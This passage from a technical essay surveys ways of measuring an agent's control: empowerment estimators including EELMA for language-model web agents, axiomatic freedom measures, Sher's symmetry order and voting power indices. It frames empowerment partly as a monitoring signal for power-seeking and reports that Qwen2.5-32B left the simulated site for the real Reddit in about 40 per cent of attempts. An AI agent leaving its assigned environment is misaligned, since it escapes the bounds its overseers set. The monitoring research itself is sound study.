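A *variational* approximation uses a model trained to predict the action from its result. Mutual information equals the average of log₂[p(a|s′)/p(a)], where p(a|s′) is the probability that the agent took action a given result s′. Replacing p(a|s′) with the model's estimate gives a value no higher than the true mutual information, and better estimates bring it closer.

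*AvE* (2020) uses a cruder measure in a system that assists people in real time. It simulates the future many times and calculates the variance of the final states instead of capacity. This increased people's success significantly in a user study, but variance can fall when empowerment rises. Suppose an agent spreads its choices evenly over the positions available to it on a line. If it can choose only 0 or 10, it has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. Adding the whole numbers in between raises its empowerment to 3.5 bits but lowers the variance to 10. Random gusts of wind would also add variance without giving the agent any control.

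A third approach is *contrastive learning*, which Vivek Myers and colleagues use in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). A model learns to tell the future that actually followed an action from futures taken from elsewhere in the data. How much better it does this when it knows the action shows how much information the action carries about the future. Myers and colleagues reward an assistant for increasing this improvement for a human's actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming, with the program text as the state and suggested code as the assistant's actions.

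Methods that learn from recorded behaviour often estimate the mutual information under that behaviour rather than the maximum. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this gives only a lower bound, because empowerment depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. Estimates also differ in what counts as an action. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates how much information a whole skill carries about future states, and compares its method mostly with methods that consider a single action.

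### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies contrastive learning to agents that read text and act by writing it. Counting states directly is unreliable with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two states though they describe the same one. The paper's algorithm, EELMA, uses a language model to turn each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then learns to score possible futures twice, once with the agent's action as input and once without it. The empowerment estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

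EELMA estimates what Song and colleagues call *effective empowerment*, which is the average mutual information between one action and the state a random number of steps later. It uses the agent's actual behaviour and doesn't take a maximum over possible behaviours. An agent that always did the same thing in the same state would therefore score zero, however much it could do. Song and colleagues varied their agents' behaviour by giving them many different goals, though the estimator doesn't use the goals. A deployed system that pursued one goal in a fixed way wouldn't have this variety.

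They propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for general ability. The supporting theorem, adapted from Myers and colleagues, is that for γ close to 1

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where E is effective empowerment, J is the agent's average discounted reward over many goals, plus a bonus for the randomness of its actions, β is how strongly it favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of J, though some of that may come from the bonus rather than from reward. The theorem also assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed over the states, so a distribution of goals comes back in.

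Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two text games where they could also compute effective empowerment directly: a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA's estimates ranked states much as the direct calculation did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). Agents that could push boxes out of the way scored higher than agents shut in by fixed ones. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Performance also fell.

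Rewording the observations made direct counting much less accurate, while EELMA's errors for individual states stayed small. The results in the appendix are worse for the Tower of Hanoi, where the average estimate fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits after rewording, against a true value of 0.295.

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with four models released in 2024 and 2025. On three of the four kinds of site, empowerment correlated strongly with discounted reward (0.83 to 0.94). The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had weaker correlations.

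Discounted reward gives less credit for slower success, and this affects the comparison between OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3:

| Site | Tasks solved, GPT-4o | Tasks solved, o3 | Empowerment, GPT-4o | Empowerment, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Shopping | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Shopping administration | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |

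The model o3 solved more tasks on three of the four sites but had lower estimated empowerment on all of them. The estimate seems to reflect how quickly an agent gets things done more than how much it can eventually do. This is a serious drawback for an observer worried about a system that may take a long time to reach its goals.

Two of the failures involved high scores for agents that did badly at their tasks. The model Qwen2.5-32B scored well on the Reddit tasks partly because it left the simulated site in about 40 per cent of its attempts, often for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues regard its score as inflated, but a safety monitor might want to know that an agent had left the simulated site. The other failure is harder to defend. In a test of customer-service agents for a retailer, small models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted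 the differences between the messages as control.

The experiment closest to power-seeking required the agent to log in before it could administer a shop. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative value reflects estimation error. Passwords accounted for most of the difference, and the gap for usernames wasn't statistically significant.

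EELMA can thus pick out a step that opens up new possibilities without anyone labelling it beforehand. But Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. Here the agent needed to log in to do its job, and the prompt they print for their web agents includes the address of the page with the passwords. The score also depends on the agent sometimes failing. If it had typed the right password every time it reached that state, the action would have carried no information, and its true score would have been zero.

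### Axioms for mutual information

Is there a reason to use mutual information beyond the analogy with communication? Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, derives it from axioms about a policy maker who chooses between institutions. She doesn't know what people want, but she has information about how they will behave. She ranks *processes*, each of which combines the rules of a game with the probabilities that the players adopt various strategies. Her ranking satisfies six axioms:

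- *Rationality*: she can compare any two processes, and her ranking is transitive.
- *Continuity*: small changes in the probabilities of strategies don't cause jumps in the ranking.
- *Outcome Equivalence*: two processes are equally good if their strategies have the same probabilities and lead to the same chances of outcomes for each player.
- *Lottery Independence*: if no player has any influence, mixing two processes with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged.
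- *Strategy Independence*: the value lost when chance takes over one choice between strategies doesn't depend on what other choices the players make.
- *Subprocess Monotonicity*: improving one part of a game improves the whole, provided that the outcomes of that part don't also occur elsewhere in the game.

The proviso in the last axiom rules out substitutions that remove a choice. Suppose a bus passenger can sit or stand, and the policy maker thinks that forcing her to sit is as good as forcing her to stand. Without the proviso, replacing "sit" with "stand" would make no difference, even though it would leave her with standing as her only option.

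Rommeswinkel restricts Lottery Independence to cases without influence so that the policy maker can prefer people's own choices to chance, even when both produce the same outcomes equally often. If each player has at least four pairs of outcomes whose difference matters, the six axioms hold exactly when the value of a process is the sum, over players, of

Uᵢ = Σ θ(μ) · ρ(x|μ) · (vᵢ(x) + dᵢ · ln[ρ(x|μ)/ρ(x)]).

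The sum is over the player's strategies μ and outcomes x. θ(μ) is the probability that the player adopts strategy μ, ρ(x|μ) is the probability of outcome x given that strategy, and ρ(x) is its overall probability. The term with vᵢ is the average worth of the outcomes to the policy maker. The remaining terms are the mutual information between the player's strategies and the outcomes, multiplied by a weight dᵢ. The theorem allows dᵢ to be any real number, so the axioms determine how to measure control but leave open whether control is good.

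If all outcomes are equally good when imposed, only the mutual information matters. If the player also has perfect control, the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcomes she chooses, which Patrick Suppes proposed as a measure of freedom in 1996. If she also chooses each available outcome equally often, entropy gives the same ranking as the number of available outcomes.

But the formula uses the frequencies with which people actually choose, not the ones that maximise the information. Rommeswinkel's main example is the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the 1950s. A black passenger told to give up her seat could yield or be arrested for refusing. Each action had a certain and different result, so the passenger's empowerment was 1 bit. If one passenger in a hundred refused, however, the mutual information was only 0.08 bits. Rommeswinkel considers the low figure right,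 because an option that almost nobody dares to take adds little to the freedom an institution offers. Yet the figure would be just as low if 99 passengers in a hundred simply preferred to stand, because the frequencies don't show whether people yielded out of fear or preference.

Empowerment violates Outcome Equivalence. Under the axiom, adding an action that nobody takes leaves a process equally good, but it can increase empowerment, which is a maximum over possible behaviour. Rommeswinkel's theorem therefore supports measures of the kind Song and colleagues estimate, not the one Klyubin and colleagues defined. The difference is considerable for an AI system that has a password it has never used. Mutual information under the system's past behaviour gives the password no weight, while empowerment counts it only if the observer can work out what using it would do.

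## Control as judged by someone neutral between outcomes

An option can add to an agent's control even if the agent will never take it. Sher gives the example of Ann, a citizen who would never criticise the government because she feels she owes it loyalty. Abolishing her right to criticise it wouldn't affect how well she can satisfy her own preferences, yet many people would say she had lost some freedom. Mutual information doesn't reflect this loss, just as it doesn't reflect the unused password, because it depends on what the agent actually chooses.

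In *Neutral freedom and freedom as control*, Sher considers only the menu. He lists conditions, or axioms, that a ranking of menus by control should satisfy, then derives the comparisons that follow. An early version of the work, *Freedom as Control* (Sher 2014), described this as a middle path between measures that depend on preferences and measures that don't. Sher argued that a measure of freedom shouldn't depend on anyone's personal tastes but has to rest on some broad value judgments, which the axioms state.

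### The axioms

Write M ≼ N for "menu N gives at least as much control as menu M". Sher's five axioms are:

- *Preorder*: M ≼ M for every menu, and if L ≼ M and M ≼ N, then L ≼ N.
- *Continuity*: if the menus M₁, M₂, … approach M, the menus N₁, N₂, … approach N, and Mᵢ ≼ Nᵢ at every step, then M ≼ N.
- *Monotonicity*: if N contains every lottery in M, then M ≼ N.
- *Independence*: for any third menu L and any λ between 0 and 1 (exclusive), M ≼ N exactly when λM + (1 − λ)L ≼ λN + (1 − λ)L.
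- *Neutrality*: relabelling the outcomes in a menu leaves its rank unchanged.

The first four come from work on flexibility by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, who assumed that the ranking is complete, meaning that it can compare any two menus. Sher drops this assumption, so some pairs of menus may be unranked. The exact wording of continuity and independence matters for incomplete rankings, and Sher takes his wording from later work by Kochov and Galaabaatar. For complete rankings, the old and new versions allow the same preferences.

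Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the measure, such as the drop in the count of options when a voter's two lotteries become identical. Two menus are close if every lottery in either one is close to some lottery in the other.

Monotonicity says that adding options never reduces control, which sets aside the dieter who would rather not be offered cake.

To motivate independence, Sher returns to the person who may go to prison abroad. In both scenarios, she goes to prison with probability 1 − λ. If she doesn't, she becomes a US citizen in scenario A and a Canadian citizen in scenario B. Since the prison and the chance of ending up there are the same in both, which scenario gives her more freedom seems to depend only on whether American or Canadian citizens have more freedom. The independence axiom in expected utility theory has the same rationale, but it applies to preferences between lotteries.

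Independence also explains why randomising adds nothing to control. Suppose the delivery robot has keys to rooms A and B, so its menu M contains two lotteries. If it can also randomise between them, its menu becomes the convex hull H, which is the line segment between the two lotteries. Every point on the segment lies halfway between one of the ends and some point on the segment. A half-and-half mixture of M and H is therefore H, and so is a half-and-half mixture of H with itself. Since the two mixtures are the same menu, independence implies that M and H give the robot equal control. The argument extends to any finite menu if M gets a smaller weight in the mixture.

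Sher adds the neutrality axiom, under which relabeling the outcomes does not change how much control a menu gives. A robot with keys to A and B therefore has as much control as one with keys to B and C. The axiom also applies to uncertain outcomes, so replacing the lottery (0.9, 0.1, 0) with (0, 0.9, 0.1) makes no difference if every other lottery in the menu is relabeled in the same way.

Sher concedes that this would be too strong a condition on a person's own taste for flexibility, because people care about some outcomes more than others. He defends it as a principle for measuring freedom when the aim is to capture only the scope for choice. It is especially natural in voting, where the standard indices of voting power do not depend on who the candidates are. Most objections to it arise because it makes the ranking depend on how the modeller has listed the outcomes.

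### The neutral judge

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that a complete ranking satisfies the first four axioms exactly when it works like Kreps's formula for flexibility. There is some probability distribution p over goals such that the ranking orders menus by

V(M) = ∫ max{u·ℓ : ℓ in M} p(du).

The integral replaces the earlier sum because there may be infinitely many possible goals. We can think of p as a hypothetical judge's expectations. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Supplement to "Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice"*, adapted the theorem to menus with finitely many lotteries, with only slight changes to the axioms.

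Sher shows that adding neutrality lets us choose a *symmetric* p, meaning that relabelling the outcomes in any set of goals leaves the probability of that set unchanged. If the judge gives probability 0.1 to wanting only room A, she also gives 0.1 each to wanting only B and wanting only C.

The proof uses the fact that relabelling a menu changes V in the same way as relabelling the goals. So if V does not depend on the labels on menus, every relabelled version of p gives the same values as p. With n outcomes there are n! relabellings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1, or six for three outcomes). The average of all n! versions of p is symmetric and also gives those values. Conversely, a symmetric p always produces a neutral ranking.

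Anyone who ranks menus in this way is a *neutral judge*. The standard version of POWER comes from one such judge, but others are quite different. One is certain she will want exactly one outcome and be indifferent between the rest. Another is certain she will rank the outcomes from worst to best in equal steps, but has no idea in which order. Sher also mentions a judge who, with three candidates, thinks all 27 ways of giving each a utility of −1, 0 or 2 are equally likely.

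Different probability distributions can give the same ranking of menus, so the probabilities in the formula needn't be anyone's literal beliefs. Suppose a judge thinks she will want only A with probability ½, only B with probability ¼ and only C with probability ¼, and that getting the one she wants would be worth 1 if it is A and 2 if it is B or C. Probability times utility is ½ for each, so she ranks menus as she would if she thought the three equally likely to be wanted and equally valuable. A neutral judge can therefore expect to want some outcomes more often than others, provided that the less likely ones would be worth proportionally more to her.

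### The symmetry order

Neutral judges often disagree, so Sher looks for the comparisons on which they all agree. He finds them by constructing a set of lotteries, the *symmetrization* S(M), from each menu M.

Suppose the robot again has keys to A and B, but someone shuffles the labels on the three rooms and the robot sees the result before choosing. It is equally likely to face a choice between A and B, A and C, or B and C. Under a plan that ranks A first, B second and C third, the robot picks A in the first two cases and B in the third. Before the shuffle, this plan yields the lottery (⅔, ⅓, 0) over A, B and C. Three rooms can be ranked in six ways, so there are six such plans, and their lotteries are the six orderings of ⅔, ⅓ and 0.

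The robot could also choose in a circle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. This plan and its reverse both yield the lottery (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is already the average of the other six, so circular plans add nothing. Sher remarks in his discussion of elections that valuing flexibility does not mean valuing inconsistency.

S(M) is the convex hull of all these lotteries, here a hexagon inside the triangle of possible lotteries. In general,

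S(M) = convex hull of (1/n!) · Σ π(M),

where π(M) is the menu M after relabelling π and the sum runs over all n! relabellings. The sum and the division mix the menus in the way described earlier for two menus, by collecting every plan the agent could make for the different cases.

The *symmetry order* then ranks N at least as high as M exactly when S(N) contains S(M). With one key, S(M) is the centre of the triangle, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). With two keys it is the hexagon, and with all three it is the whole triangle. Each set contains the one before, so more keys mean more control. If every outcome on the menu is certain, the symmetry order ranks menus by their number of options, which agrees with the result of Pattanaik and Xu.

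It also solves the problem of the shared bicycle, where counting found eleven options however often the neighbours took it. If the bicycle is available with probability q, the owner's menu is a mixture: with probability q he can choose freely among ten destinations and home, and otherwise he has to stay at home. Independence lets us treat the two parts separately, so S(M) is the full set of lotteries over the eleven outcomes, shrunk towards its centre to a fraction q of its width. That fraction is ⅔ if the neighbours have the bicycle one time in three and ⅚ if they have it one time in six, so the second arrangement leaves him with more control. For every neutral judge, the first arrangement removes a third of the difference in value between owning the bicycle outright and having no choice.

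### Why the axioms lead to this ranking

Every comparison in the symmetry order follows from the axioms in a few steps.

- By neutrality, M ranks equal to each of its relabelled versions.
- By independence, we can therefore replace each relabelled version in the average with M itself. The average of M with itself contains M and lies inside M's convex hull. Since M and its hull rank equal, this average does too.
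- Taking the hull once more changes nothing, so M ranks equal to S(M).
- If S(N) contains S(M), monotonicity gives S(M) ≼ S(N), and hence M ≼ N.

Sher points out that anyone who rejects one of these comparisons has to reject one of the axioms. The symmetry order itself satisfies all five axioms, so they can't force any comparison that it leaves out. It is therefore the *coarsest* ranking the axioms allow, meaning that every ranking that satisfies them includes all of the symmetry order's comparisons and may add others.

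We still need to show that this is what all neutral judges agree on. Suppose a judge knows the utilities in her goal u but not which outcomes they belong to, and thinks every assignment equally likely. Her value for M is what the best lottery in M is worth to her, averaged over all the assignments. Shuffling the utilities has the same effect as shuffling the labels on the menu, so her best plan is one of the plans used to build S(M), and her value for M is the highest value of u·ℓ among the lotteries ℓ in S(M). Every neutral judge's value is an average of such values over different goals u. All neutral judges therefore agree that N is at least as good as M exactly when, for every u, the best lottery in S(N) is at least as good as the best lottery in S(M).

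There is clearly a consensus for N if S(N) contains S(M). Now suppose some lottery ℓ in S(M) lies outside S(N). Because S(N) is convex and includes its own edges, a flat boundary fits between ℓ and S(N), by the *separating hyperplane theorem*. For three outcomes, this boundary is a straight line across the triangle. We can choose utilities for which expected utility rises as we cross the boundary towards ℓ. With these utilities, ℓ is better than anything in S(N), and a judge who has them in an unknown order prefers M to N. So a consensus for N exists only if S(N) contains S(M).

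Without neutrality, all judges who value flexibility agree in ranking N at least as high as M exactly when N's convex hull contains M's, with no relabelling. This ranking can't compare a robot locked in room A with one that has keys to B and C, since a judge who is certain to want A prefers the first. Basteck and Lojkine prove a result with the same logic for collective decisions, using sets of options instead of hulls. They consider rules under which nobody gains by misreporting her preferences, and assume that any outcome relevant to an agent might be her favourite. One rule then leaves her at least as well off as another in every case exactly when it always gives her a menu that includes everything the other would. This result doesn't assume neutrality, but it leaves two menus unranked whenever each has an option the other lacks.

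### Two outcomes

With only two outcomes, a lottery is a single number, the probability of the second outcome, and a menu is a set of numbers between 0 and 1. Let a be the lowest number in the menu and b the highest. Swapping the outcomes turns a into 1 − a and b into 1 − b. The largest number we can get by averaging one choice from the original menu and one from the swapped menu is

½ · b + ½ · (1 − a) = ½ + (b − a)/2,

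and in the same way the smallest is ½ − (b − a)/2. So S(M) is the interval of length b − a centred on ½. Of two such intervals, the longer always contains the shorter. The symmetry order can therefore compare any two menus, and it ranks them by b − a, the agent's *influence*. In ordinary two-candidate elections this gives the same ranking as the Banzhaf index.

Every neutral judge ranks menus the same way here, except one who is sure she will be indifferent to everything. A neutral judge considers a goal that favours the second outcome by some amount just as likely as a goal that favours the first outcome by the same amount. She would choose b if her goal favoured the second outcome and a if it favoured the first, so her average utility depends on the menu only through b − a.

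The two faulty light switches, which differed in empowerment, therefore rank equally. The first lets the agent choose between a ¼ and a ¾ chance of light, and the second between 0 and ½. Both have an influence of ½, and for both S(M) is the interval from ¼ to ¾.

Each switch is equivalent to having a perfect switch half the time and no choice the other half. When the agent has no choice, a coin decides whether the light is on with the first switch, and the light is always off with the second. The axioms of neutrality and independence imply that all situations without choice give equal control, and therefore that the two switches do too. Anyone who thinks the second switch gives more control, perhaps because "off" is completely reliable, has to reject one of these axioms.

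To show what each axiom contributes, Sher gives two rankings that each violate only one. The ranking that violates independence scores a menu by the highest probability the agent can give to either outcome. It puts {0.5, 0.9}, which scores 0.9, above {0.2, 0.7}, which scores 0.8 because choosing 0.2 gives the first outcome a probability of 0.8. Yet {0.2, 0.7} lets the agent change the probability by 0.5, compared with 0.4 for {0.5, 0.9}. The ranking that violates neutrality scores a menu by the highest available probability of the second outcome. It puts an election that candidate 2 is certain to win, whatever anyone does, above an ordinary majority vote.

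### Where neutral judges disagree

With three or more outcomes, some pairs of menus have no ranking. Sher gives an example with three outcomes and two neutral judges. The first judge will want one of the outcomes, giving it utility 1 and the others 0. The second will want to avoid one of the outcomes, giving it utility 0 and the others 1. Neither knows in advance which outcome it will be, and both consider all three equally likely.

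One menu guarantees a choice between two of the three outcomes, like the robot's keys to A and B. The first judge gets what she wants unless it is C, so the menu is worth ⅔ to her. The second judge can always avoid the bad outcome, so the menu is worth 1 to her. Sher's rival menu is worth 7/9 to the first judge and 8/9 to the second. A menu that gives the robot all three keys with probability ⅔, and sends it to a fixed room with no choice with probability ⅓, has exactly these values.

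- With all three keys, both judges get utility 1.
- With no choice, the first judge gets ⅓ on average, since the fixed room is the one she wants a third of the time. The second gets ⅔, since it is a room she can accept two thirds of the time.
- The first judge's value is therefore ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · ⅓ = 7/9.
- The second judge's value is ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · ⅔ = 8/9.

| Menu | Judge who will want one outcome | Judge who will want to avoid one outcome |
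|---|---|---|
| Certain choice between two outcomes | 2/3 | 1 |
| Choice among all three with probability 2/3, otherwise no choice | 7/9 | 8/9 |

The first judge prefers the gamble and the second prefers the certain choice. A judge with independent uniform utilities, like the one used in the standard version of POWER, is indifferent. The certain choice is worth ⅔ to her, and the gamble is worth ⅔ · ¾ + ⅓ · ½, which is also ⅔.

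The symmetrization of the certain choice is the hexagon from before. The symmetrization of the gamble is a smaller copy of the whole triangle, with corners at the three orderings of (7/9, 1/9, 1/9). These corners lie outside the hexagon, where no probability exceeds ⅔. The hexagon's corners lie outside the smaller triangle, where every probability is at least 1/9. Neither set contains the other, so the symmetry order does not rank the two options.

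Sher's axioms don't rank the gamble against the certain choice when q, the probability of getting all three keys, is above ½ but below 1. The gamble is worth (1 + 2q)/3 to the first judge and (2 + q)/3 to the second. If q is at most ½, neither judge prefers the gamble, and the smaller triangle fits inside the hexagon, so the certain choice ranks higher. The gamble ranks higher only if q is exactly 1. Even at 99 per cent, the second judge slightly prefers two certain keys, which are worth 1 to her, to the gamble, which is worth 0.997. Most people would surely say that a 99 per cent chance of complete control is more control than a certain choice between two rooms out of three, but Sher's axioms neither support nor contradict this judgement.

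Tarsney's veto menu (ruling out one room) and boost menu (favouring one room) are unranked for the same reason. Relabelling the rooms leaves each menu unchanged, so S(M) is the menu's convex hull. Neither hull contains the other. The boost menu includes a lottery that gives one room ⅗, but no lottery in the veto menu's hull gives any room more than ½. The veto menu includes a lottery that gives one room 0, but no lottery in the boost menu's hull gives any room less than ⅕.

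One response is to pick a single neutral judge and use her ranking of all menus. Sher describes several candidates, including the judge who ranks outcomes in equal steps and judges who want the result to fall within a random set of k outcomes. All of them satisfy the axioms, so any of them would extend the symmetry order without contradicting it. He sees an obstacle to justifying the choice of judge, though not necessarily an insurmountable one. Whenever the symmetry order doesn't rank N at least as high as M, there is some goal that M serves better on average across all the ways of assigning the goal's utilities to outcomes. This is a reason not to rank N higher, and it doesn't depend on favouring a particular outcome. To override it, one would have to explain why goals with that pattern of utilities should count for less, for instance why wanting to avoid one outcome matters less than wanting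 to achieve one.

When the symmetry order leaves a pair unranked, POWER can still rank it using its chosen distribution over goals. The symmetry order therefore separates the comparisons that depend on this choice from those that don't. This helps an observer who wants to know how far a measured increase in control depends on assumptions about goals. It is less useful for setting an alarm threshold, because the order gives no number and may leave the pair unranked.

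### Having no choice and having better information

All menus with a single lottery rank equal, and they rank below every menu with two or more different lotteries. If an agent has only one lottery, averaging it over all relabellings gives every outcome the same probability, 1/n, whatever the lottery was, so S(M) is a single point. With more than one lottery, S(M) contains that point and others. A robot locked in room A, a robot locked in room B and a robot that a coin sends to one or the other all have the same minimal control. Independence also gets much of its strength from this equal ranking, because we can remove the part of a menu in which the agent has no choice and compare what is left.

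An agent can also gain control by learning something, even if it has no new actions. Sher models this with an unknown state of the world, a signal that depends on the state, and a decision the agent makes after seeing the signal. An outcome is a state paired with a decision. Each plan for responding to the signal yields a lottery over outcomes, and the menu is the set of all these lotteries.

Take again the lamp that shows which of two buttons opens which door. Button 1 opens the left door under wiring 1 and the right door under wiring 2, and the two wirings are equally likely. There are four combinations of wiring and button, written here in the order 1-1, 1-2, 2-1, 2-2. An agent that sees the lamp has four plans:

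| Plan | Lottery |
|---|---|
| Open the left door | (½, 0, 0, ½) |
| Open the right door | (0, ½, ½, 0) |
| Always press button 1 | (½, 0, ½, 0) |
| Always press button 2 | (0, ½, 0, ½) |

An agent that can't see the lamp has only the last two lotteries on its menu, so by monotonicity it has no more control than one that can. If the lamp shows the wrong wiring one time in four, an agent that relies on it to open the left door gets (⅜, ⅛, ⅛, ⅜). This lottery isn't on the menu of the agent with the reliable lamp, but it lies in that menu's convex hull, because it is ¾ of the first lottery plus ¼ of the second. The agent with the reliable lamp could produce it by acting, one time in four, as if the lamp showed the other wiring.

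The general proof works in the same way. One signal is *more informative* than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. An agent with the better signal can add the noise itself and follow any plan possible with the worse one. The menu with the worse signal therefore lies inside the convex hull of the menu with the better signal, so better information never reduces control. The definition comes from the statistician David Blackwell. He showed in the early 1950s that one signal is more informative than another in this sense exactly when every expected-utility maximiser would want it at least as much, whatever her decision and prior beliefs.

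The proof doesn't rely on neutrality, so everyone who values flexibility will agree with the comparison, including people who care far more about some outcomes than others. It does assume that nothing else changes when the agent learns more. If other people find out that the agent is better informed and respond by locking doors, its menu may shrink.

Suppose a program has one attempt at entering a server's password, which is equally likely to be any of a thousand strings. The two outcomes are getting into the server and staying out. Before the program learns the password, it can choose between a 0.001 chance of getting in and no chance, so its influence is 0.001. Once it knows the password, its influence is 1. It could already type the right string before it knew which one was right, so counting the strings it can type would not reveal the change.

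## Power indices and the probability of making a difference

Voting theorists measure a person's control by how often her choice would change the result, given what everyone else does. A voter is *pivotal*, or decisive, if changing her vote would change the winner with the other votes unchanged. Her *pivotality* is the probability that she is pivotal, and these theorists define her power as this probability.

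Measuring power by pivotality requires no utilities and avoids the common mistake of equating power with votes held. Suppose three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company and decide by simple majority. Any two can outvote the third, so the smallest shareholder is pivotal as often as each of the others.

### Two indices for one committee

A voter's chance of being pivotal depends on how likely the others are to vote each way, and the two standard indices make different assumptions about this. Suppose a committee has a chair with two votes and three members with one vote each, and a motion needs three of the five votes. It passes if the chair and at least one member support it, or if all three members do. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) uses an equivalent rule as an example.

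The *Penrose–Banzhaf index* assumes that every other voter tosses a fair coin. With n voters in all, it is

βᵢ = (number of sets of other voters that lose without i and win with i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The three members can vote in eight ways. The chair is pivotal in the six where they don't all agree, so her index is ¾. A member is pivotal only if the chair votes one way and the other two members both vote the other way. That happens in two of the eight ways the chair and those two members can vote, so each member's index is ¼.

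The *Shapley–Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, imagines the voters joining a motion's supporters one at a time in random order. It is the probability that voter i is the one who turns a losing group into a winning one:

φᵢ = Σ (|S| − 1)! · (n − |S|)! / n!,

where the sum is over all groups S that win with i and lose without her, and |S| is the size of the group. The chair completes a winning group if she comes second or third, so her index is ½. The indices always add up to 1, because every order has exactly one pivotal voter. The members split the other half equally, so each has ⅙.

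The mathematician Philip Straffin showed that the Shapley–Shubik index can also be derived without ordering the voters. If each of the other voters votes yes with probability p, the chair is pivotal unless all three members vote the same way, so her probability of being pivotal is 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p). For a member, it is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Setting p to ½ gives the Banzhaf index, and averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

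| Voter | Probability of being pivotal, given p | Banzhaf (p = ½) | Shapley–Shubik (average over p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3p(1 − p) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Each member | p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Both indices give the chair three times as much power as a member, but only by coincidence. If one member leaves and a motion still needs three votes, nothing can pass without the chair. The Banzhaf indices remain ¾ and ¼, while the chair's Shapley–Shubik index rises to ⅔ and each remaining member's stays at ⅙. The chair's Shapley–Shubik index rises because the new veto matters most when nearly everyone else is in favour, and averaging over p gives those cases more weight than coin tosses do.

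The choice of index can even determine whether a fair voting rule is possible. Dhar and colleagues consider two-candidate voting rules that never produce a tie, treat the candidates alike and never count a vote against the candidate it was cast for. For 16 voters, at least one such rule gives everyone the same Banzhaf index, but none gives everyone the same Shapley–Shubik index.

### Influence or a share of the prize

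Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that the two indices measure different things. *Influence power* is a voter's ability to affect whether a bill passes. It requires no bargaining, so it makes sense even in a secret ballot, and the outcome of the vote affects everyone however they voted. *Prize power* is the share a voter can expect of something that only the winners divide, such as ministerial posts. It assumes that voters make deals, and is always relative, since a bigger share for one voter means a smaller share for the rest.

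They assign the Banzhaf index to influence and the Shapley–Shubik index to prizes. To support the first assignment, they point out that people trying to measure influence keep reinventing the same formula. For example, the political philosopher Brian Barry dismissed Banzhaf's index as a "gimmick" and then proposed a measure of decisiveness identical to Penrose's.

A dispute about the European Union shows the problem with confusing the two. One calculation for the fifteen-member Council of Ministers used Banzhaf indices rescaled to add up to 1. Four Mediterranean countries had a combined share of about 0.32 when they voted separately but only 0.247 if they merged into a bloc. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc if doing so reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover reply that this would be a good objection if the numbers were shares of a prize.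 But the bloc's probability of being pivotal would be 0.355, more than the sum of the four separate probabilities, 0.325. Its share falls only because the total for all the voters rises. They also caution against relying on such sums, since several countries can be pivotal at once.

A measure of control shouldn't have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose five people choose between two candidates, and each votes by tossing a coin. Under majority rule, each person is pivotal with probability ⅜, because the other four split evenly in six of sixteen cases. If they instead draw lots for one person to decide alone, each is pivotal with probability ⅕. Sher describes control as a scarce resource that institutions can allocate well or badly, and drawing lots wastes some of it. The Shapley–Shubik index doesn't reflect this loss, since it gives everyone ⅕ either way.

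Straffin's result makes the division between the indices less sharp than Felsenthal and Machover suggest, because it lets one read the Shapley–Shubik index as a probability of being pivotal too. They regard all such probability models as mere representations and think that only Shapley's postulates for dividing a prize can justify the index. But if a motion popular with one committee member tends to be popular with most, the average over p may describe the members' influence better than independent coin tosses do.

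### Why the symmetry order agrees with pivotality

Under a *monotonic* two-candidate rule, voting for a candidate never makes the other one win. For any voter, one of three things must then be true of the other votes:

- Candidate 2 wins whatever she does, with probability x.
- Candidate 1 wins whatever she does, with probability y.
- Whichever candidate she votes for wins, with probability z.

Her pivotality is z. If she votes for candidate 2, that candidate wins with probability x + z, and if she votes for candidate 1, candidate 2 wins with probability x. Her influence is the difference between these probabilities, which is also z. With two outcomes, S(M) is an interval centred on ½ whose length is the agent's influence, so here it runs from ½ − z/2 to ½ + z/2. An interval with a larger z contains any interval with a smaller z, so the symmetry order ranks voters and elections by pivotality.

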